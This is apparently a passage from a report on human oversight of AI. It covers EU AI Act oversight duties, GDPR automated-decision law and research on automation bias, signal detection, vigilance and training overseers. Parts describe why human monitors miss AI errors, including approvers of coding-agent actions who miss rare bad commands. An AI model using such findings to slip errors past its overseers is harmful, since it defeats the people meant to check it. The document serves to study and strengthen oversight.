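Article 14 requires approval before action in one case, remote biometric identification. This is when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, so by the causal test these people are in the loop.

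Suppose, using invented rates, that each reviewer stops 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If they err independently, only 16% of false matches get past both, but together they reject almost 10% of true matches. The second reviewer stops fewer additional false matches if both tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when the system has picked out two people who really do look alike. A second reviewer who simply trusts the first stops no additional false matches, so the word "separately" is important.

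EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Competence, training and authority

The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not specify training hours, a syllabus or an examination. The Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, adds that relying on the instructions for use is not enough, and that a "human-in-the-loop" needs skills specific to the system.

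Training is only one item on that list. A night-shift trainee who has taken every course on the CT tool but isn't allowed to switch it off lacks authority. A radiologist who has only a minute to review each draft probably lacks support. If a rule like this had applied to Uber before the crash in Tempe, the company's weak supervision of its drivers would have been a more promising ground for complaint than their training.

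Article 26 also covers some of the powers of people in command. A deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer must also keep whatever automatic logs it controls for at least six months, so a hospital whose contract leaves the logs with the provider would not have to keep any.

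Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader. It covers the staff of every provider and deployer, including office workers who use a chatbot to write advertisements. AI literacy here means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way, and awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

In July 2026, the EU weakened this duty through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden on smaller ones.

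Organisations still have to take some action, but *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed.

The change to Article 4 matters more for people who approve a coding agent's actions than for overseers of high-risk systems, whose competence and training Article 26 separately requires. Coding agents will usually fall outside the high-risk categories. In that case, the employer must support the approvers' AI literacy, but the Act does not require the employer to show that they can recognise a dangerous command.

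### When the rules apply

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, original wording | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4, current wording | 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
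| Articles 14 and 26, for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The CT tool would normally be a medical device, so the last date applies to it. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Part of Article 14 may never apply to some medical tools. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, for Annex I products if the product's own safety law gives equal protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 this way, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

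### Awareness of automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise Article 14 for requiring only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. However, a radiologist who knows about the bias can still skim the fortieth unflagged scan of a shift. A lighter workload might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, but Article 14 doesn't clearly require one.

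The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over the causes of automation bias than the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, working conditions and most of the training. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that the deployers control its causes.

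As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, and the legislative history does not explain the choice. People also show algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider worried about Article 14 could design its CT tool to express constant doubt about its own output, and radiologists might then dismiss correct flags and miss bleeds. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may be accepting some errors of this kind to preserve human autonomy.

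The provision is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and people can rarely tell from one wrong decision whether bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the work, including the time stamps on decisions. A log showing that a radiologist signed forty reports in ten minutes would be strong evidence.

Often there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. In one example, a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would close the gap. If an overseer lets the selection stand, the outcome doesn't show whether they deferred to the tool or thought about it carefully.

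Article 14 doesn't apply to a system listed in Annex III if its provider decides that the system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this if, for example, the system only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Even so, the person may still defer to the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier themselves develop the best reply to the main criticism. Article 14 first requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and it introduces the five abilities as means to that end. If overseers are aware of the bias but keep approving wrong outputs, the oversight is not effective, so a warning in the manual is not enough. This reading fits the text well. The loose wording is also useful while research on remedies is unsettled, because a law that prescribed one technique could lock in a poor one.

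That answers the objection that the law requires only awareness, but leaves open how effective oversight has to be. A measured catch rate would be better evidence than anything about an overseer's state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system, and would settle for technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, or for a checklist that psychologists have verified.

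### The Spanish guide and the draft European standard

Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, proposes a test that needs fewer resources. In its non-binding guide of December 2025, it recommends that providers include a "forced error mode" that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, a system suggests an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to notice and correct it. Deployers would use the mode before the system goes live and again in training, and analyse how people respond. Because the errors are seeded, deployers can calculate the share that people catch.

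AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause real harm. But overseers usually know when they are in a test environment and may be more careful there than on an ordinary night shift, so the result reflects their ability more than their usual performance.

The guide also goes further than the Act on training. It says everyone who works with a high-risk system should learn how it was designed to meet the Act's requirements, how to use its monitoring screens and how the organisation manages its risks. They should then be assessed on what they have learned. The Commission's guidance on Article 4, by contrast, does not require employers to measure what their staff know. AESIA wants particular attention to training when a new version of the system arrives.

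Two other recommendations would help people in command. The system should record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took, which would let a hospital count overrides even if radiologists never reported them. It should also be possible to shut the system down immediately, and there should be a plan for continuing the work.

AESIA wrote the guide as a stopgap until European standards are ready. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The draft standard for oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency, but following it creates no such presumption while it remains a draft. According to AESIA, it was still under development in December 2025, and in July 2026 the EU gave the delay in preparing standards as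 one reason for the Omnibus.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies to some of these arrangements. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person consents, if a contract requires such a decision, or if a law authorises the decision with safeguards. The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person make the final decision.

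The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited that tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that a consumer was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and wanted to know how the agency had arrived at it. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender decides whether to grant credit. National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* reports that the court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

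A loan officer who has to sign every refusal is in the loop, but if the officer turns down everyone below a certain score, the decision still falls under Article 22. The case is harder to judge when the officer examines each applicant's finances and usually reaches the same result as the score. As with approval rates for coding agents, frequent agreement does not show whether anyone checked. The lender would need other evidence, such as files that record what the officer looked at and cases where the officer departed from the score.

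Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act concerns how the provider and deployer set up oversight, while the court looked at what determined the outcome.

The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act contains a similar idea. Its rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same test applies to other organisations under the UK's version of the GDPR, according to *Automated decision-making*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

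Another legal summary, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, explains that employers have to show that human involvement is active and genuine, and that the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A weekly audit of rejected job applicants would fail, because the rejections have already gone out. A recruiter with ten minutes to veto each rejection could pass, but probably not for rejections that went out while the recruiter was away.

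Failing the UK test now has milder consequences. Since 5 February 2026, the UK has generally permitted solely automated decisions with safeguards, having previously prohibited them with narrow exceptions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An employer can therefore admit that a process is automated and provide these safeguards, which may protect applicants better than a recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

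### Military commitments

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered Maven even if a European army had used the system for the strikes on Iran. Armed forces have their own, less specific rules.

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It also calls for training that teaches operators and commanders what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Because the directive is about weapons, it is less clear how far it applies to a tool like Maven, which proposes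 targets for people to approve.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other countries have endorsed, does cover decision-support systems. Under its training clause, people who use military AI or approve its use should understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments suited to the context and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. This is a more demanding aim than the awareness that Article 14 mentions, but the declaration is not legally binding. Some Central Command staff reportedly believed that Maven would point out old intelligence, and such training should have corrected that belief.

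## Why overseers miss errors and trust AI too much

People who expect an automated system to point out a problem have less reason to look for it themselves. Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance since the early 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits. They attribute it more to how people divide their attention than to laziness or blind faith in machines.

### Attention, past reliability and the effort of checking

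*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. It traces both to people's limited attention when they have several things to do.

Suppose a radiologist on a night shift has to read scans, answer the phone and advise the emergency doctors. Closely checking a scan that the AI tool has not flagged takes time from the other tasks, and after several hundred scans without a known miss, the check seems to achieve nothing. The radiologist starts to skim and catches fewer of the tool's misses. The tool then appears more reliable than it is, so the radiologist sees even less reason to look closely. This can continue until a failure is too obvious to overlook.

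The same shortage of attention can cause automation bias when the tool makes a recommendation. The radiologist may accept a flag without opening last year's scan, open the scan but discount it because it conflicts with the flag, or look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. A log of which images the radiologist opened would reveal only the first of these failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a strong claim, but it fits a later trial, covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

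Most of the evidence for the role of competing tasks comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

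Some people in the constant-reliability condition had a routine that performed poorly throughout, so steady performance may make people less watchful even when it is poor. People whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Mackworth's clock-watchers also had no other task and still got worse, but their signals were fainter and their sessions lasted up to two hours. Removing an overseer's other tasks probably helps them catch conspicuous failures over a short period. These results are only weak evidence that one of Uber's safety drivers would have stayed attentive for a whole shift without the tablet.

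### Simulated flights with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others.

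| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them. They could have caught each mistake by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate.

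The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 events where it failed. But the total counts every event equally. If the events the aid got wrong had mattered about twice as much as the ordinary ones, the students would have done better without it.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they relied on it. Students who agreed that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

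In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Each pair watched the same screen, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The result is therefore weaker evidence about two people who judge a case separately, as the AI Act will require for biometric matches.

### Errors that careful people make

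Some omission errors are not caused by complacency. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The software helped some readers with some cases but made other readers' decisions worse, even though readers reported distrusting it.

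They suggest several ways this can happen. False marks take time to examine, so even a reader who does not defer to the software at all may have to hurry through the rest of the image and miss a cancer there. Another reader notices a slightly suspicious feature and, without the software, would have recalled the woman for further tests to be safe. With the software, the reader waits to see whether it marks the feature, and does not recall her if it doesn't. This reader has looked carefully and seen everything, but now demands stronger evidence before acting.

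An auditor would record an omission error in both cases. More time might prevent the first reader's error, but it would do little for the second reader, who needs a different rule for unmarked features.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they intervene. Engineers developed it for radar, and psychologists later applied it to human judgment.

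In signal detection theory, every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, who intervenes when it passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the ranges overlap because some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows two bell curves of the same width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones.

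Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the overseer cannot tell right from wrong at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means that the overseer is lenient and lets doubtful outputs through. The two rates that matter are then

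catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

rate of needless interventions = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An organisation that has measured both rates can also work backwards. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ is z(catch rate) minus z(needless rate), and c is minus half their sum.

Suppose an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 reviews 1,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong. With a neutral criterion, the overseer catches 77% of the errors, or about eight, and intervenes needlessly on 23% of the correct outputs, or about 224. With a criterion of 1 and the same ability to recognise a wrong output, the overseer catches only about four errors and intervenes needlessly about 40 times.

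If told to be more suspicious, the lenient overseer would therefore catch four more errors but also make 184 more needless interventions. Better evidence would be a much better remedy. If it raised d′ from 1.5 to 3, the overseer could catch nine errors with the same 40 needless interventions.

The Stockholm scans give a real example, if a reported bleed counts as the intervention and a healthy scan as a right output. The first reader's d′ comes to 3.63 and the best tool's to 3.61, so they were about equally good at telling bleeds from healthy scans. The tool found seven more bleeds because its criterion was lower, 0.50 against 0.72, which also explains why it raised more false alarms. (These figures describe how well each of them read scans. Nobody in Stockholm measured how well radiologists detect the tool's errors.)

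The people who supervised Yan's simulated assistant had a pooled sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7. These figures can't be calculated for Anthropic's testers without their refusal rate for harmless commands, so their low catch rate could reflect poor sensitivity, a very lenient criterion or both. The effect of approval fatigue is unclear for the same reason, since it might make people worse at spotting bad requests or only less willing to stop for them.

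### Why rare errors make people lenient

An overseer who wants to minimise total cost should intervene when the expected harm of letting the output through exceeds the expected cost of a needless intervention. At a distance c from the midpoint, a given degree of suspicion is e^(d′·c) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If p is the base rate of errors, setting the two expected costs equal and solving for c gives

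best criterion = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a missed error ]

As errors become rarer, (1 − p)/p grows and the best criterion becomes more lenient. When 1% of outputs are wrong, the ratio is 99. The table shows the results for the overseer with a d′ of 1.5.

| Cost of a missed error, relative to a needless intervention | Best criterion | Errors caught, of 10 | Needless interventions, of 990 |
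|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 times | 2.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 22 times | 1.0 | 4 | 40 |
| 99 times | 0 | 8 | 224 |

When a missed error and a needless intervention are equally bad, this overseer does best by approving almost everything. If a missed error is 22 times as bad, the correct catch rate is 40%, even though that looks careless.

The best criterion depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. At the invented prices used earlier for the hospital, €20,000 for a missed bleed and €20 for a review, the cost ratio is 1,000. That puts the best criterion well below zero, and this overseer ought to take a second look at nearly four-fifths of the correct outputs. But the radiologist notices each delay at once, while a miss harms a patient, perhaps days later. A radiologist who weighs only the consequences they notice will review far fewer outputs than the hospital would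 want, without being lazy or irrational.

Experiments on visual search show that people do become more lenient when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues simulated baggage screening by having volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After later experiments, the same group attributed the effect to a change in how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, with no loss in their ability to tell targets from other objects. Several attempts to talk people out of it failed.

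The effect also occurs among professionals. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported that they had slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening clinic's normal workload over several months, so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

The rarity of bad actions may therefore explain part of the gap in catch rates between Yan's participants, who saw them often, and Anthropic's testers, who saw only one. Because errors become rarer as an AI system improves, its overseers become less likely to catch each one that remains, even if they never tire or come to trust the system too much.

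### Wrong advice in radiology, data annotation and pathology

The cockpit studies used students, but trained professionals can also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

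| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced group was wrong on more than half of the images with a bad suggestion. A hospital that compared its radiologists only on cases the AI handles well would not discover which of them can overrule it.

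It is less clear how much of this drop the suggestions caused. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly without one, and those 12 may have been harder than the rest. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. By the argument about rare errors, such frequent errors should have made the radiologists more vigilant than usual, so the experiment may understate how often they would accept a bad suggestion in practice.

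In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 ordinary Americans checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants, chosen at random, had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others.

Participants who had to correct the figures could see the same tables as everyone else, so errors were just as easy for them to spot, but acting on an error took more work. Some presumably noticed a wrong figure and let it pass, while others may have stopped looking for errors they did not want to fix. The same could happen to a radiologist who has to write a new report for every draft they reject.

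Beck and colleagues also surveyed the participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task, in what looked like an unrelated study. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic trait. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. A performance bonus had no consistent effect. But the researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so the result does not show that making someone more sceptical would make them more accurate.

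Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, came closer to showing a change of mind. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases, an expert switched from a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

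The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because experts relied more on the AI's figure. Experts with more professional experience, and those who were more confident in their first estimates, relied on it less.

The 7% probably slightly overstates automation bias. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give exactly the same answer, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some experts might have moved from a right answer to a wrong one anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also report an anchoring effect, in which seeing a number shifts a later estimate, because the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first one did. But giving equal weight to two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, and is a bias only if the expert had reason to know that the AI's figure was worse.

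### Experts who resist wrong advice

Some experts do not follow wrong advice at all. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without an AI tool. The AI had wrongly marked some healthy arteries. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the tool and 7 of 30 with it. The number of normal ratings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

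A simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), had a similar result. Trainees recommended the right next step for 84% of breast-imaging cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among those early in their training but stayed stable among those near the end.

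Neither result refutes Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that experts are vulnerable. The very experienced group in the aneurysm study produced only 30 of the relevant readings, too few to rule out a modest effect. That study also tested whether false marks lead readers to see aneurysms that are not there. Experts can check a false mark by examining the marked artery, but when the tool misses an aneurysm, it doesn't prompt them to look there. Expertise may therefore protect people much better against commission errors than against omission errors.

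*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) finds that studies contradict each other on automation bias. Many report it, some find little or none, and those that find it disagree about its size and causes. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions to vague task descriptions and too few tests with the people who would actually use the system. An accountant would be better able to check an AI's answer about a company's emissions than a member of the public who has never read an emissions table.

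The most encouraging evidence comes from large trials in real clinics. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readers without AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists may still have accepted some of the AI's errors, but it helped them find more cancers than it led them to miss.

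### Rejecting good advice

Overseers can also trust AI too little. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the thing to detect is rare. In Stockholm, the two weaker tools wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the healthy scans, but because bleeds were rare, about half of their flags were false. A radiologist who learns to ignore such a tool will also ignore its correct flags.

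Algorithm aversion makes this worse because people judge a machine's errors harshly. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it outperformed humans overall. An overseer's trust can therefore swing from too high to too low after one memorable failure, even though one failure is weak evidence of the system's error rate.

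People also tend to give advice too little weight when nothing has gone wrong. Researchers measure this weight by how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway would generally be reasonable for good, independent advice, but that people move only about 30% of the way on average. General practitioners who received AI advice on cancer risk moved 54% of the way.

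The radiologists in the mammography experiment made the same mistake. Even when the suggestion was correct, they gave the wrong grade to about one image in five. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model scored 92% by itself. Access to the model may have helped so little because the physicians rejected its good answers, or because they asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

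### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show that a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. If overseers accepted every right output and corrected every wrong one, the pair would always do at least as well. The standard measure of the gap is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect.

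In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse peer-reviewed experiments involving generative AI. They compared the results with their own 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
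| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the two alone. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to one kind of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) pointed out that the shortfall disappeared in the 2024 data among studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have meant that newer systems were solving the problem, but the 2026 results make that less likely.

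How well a human and an AI perform together depends heavily on which of them is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 when the human was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. A person who is worse than the AI at a task tends to overrule it when it is right. In the same data, combinations lost performance when the task was to make a decision, which is what most overseers do, and gained when it was to create something.

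These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or company because the results varied enormously between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Picking the better of the two partners after seeing their scores slightly favours that partner, since it may have been lucky. AI agents screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, many of the papers must have tested models that are now well behind the best.

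Most of these experiments measure average performance, which is also a poor match for the purpose of oversight because it counts trivial and disastrous errors in much the same way. An overseer who slightly lowers average performance but reliably stops the few outputs that would kill someone is worth having. The meta-analyses neither show that such overseers are common nor rule them out.

A person can improve on a strong AI's judgments only if the two make different errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates how different the errors must be for the pair to outperform either alone, and finds the conditions surprisingly strict. In tests on real forecasting questions, current models did not meet these conditions, and prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

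The Stockholm radiologists and their best tool complemented each other well, but they still missed the same bleeds more often than chance would predict. Of the 176 bleeds, the first reader missed 13.6% and the tool missed 9.7%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about two of the same bleeds. They both missed seven, presumably because a faint bleed is hard for anyone to see. The first reader found 86% of all bleeds but only 59% of those the tool had missed. An overseer's catch rate on the tool's errors is therefore likely to be lower than their accuracy on ordinary scans, even before the tool influences them.

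## Training overseers to recognise AI errors

A hospital can train its radiologists to catch the CT tool's errors by telling them that the tool sometimes fails, letting them work with it while it fails, or teaching them which scans it gets wrong. Many courses mix these methods, but researchers have tested them mostly separately, and the results differ considerably.

A general warning may only lower radiologists' criterion for rejecting a flag, so that they reject more flags, both true and false. To improve their ability to tell true flags from false ones (their sensitivity, or d′), training has to get them to look more closely at the images or teach them what the tool's errors look like.

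### Telling people that a system can fail

The students in Skitka's flight simulations knew that their aid could be wrong, and still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. A longer explanation may not help much either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, the text did make students reject more of the correct advice.

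This is worse than a general rise in suspicion, which should have led students to reject more of the wrong advice too. A null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but the text did not teach students to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Urging people to be sceptical of AI advice has also had disappointing results. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI system, and the researchers deliberately lowered the quality of the advice as the experiments went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the German research programme that includes the project.

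Explanation seems to work better when people also practise. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on chatbots. The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer, put it to the chatbot, judged the answer and tried again if necessary.

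Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask it, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately.

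Their sensitivity to the difference between complete and incomplete questions was 0.53, against 0.28 for the others, but this gap was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem they had noticed. That would be useful for overseers too, since a radiologist's doubts about a draft don't help if the radiologist signs it anyway.

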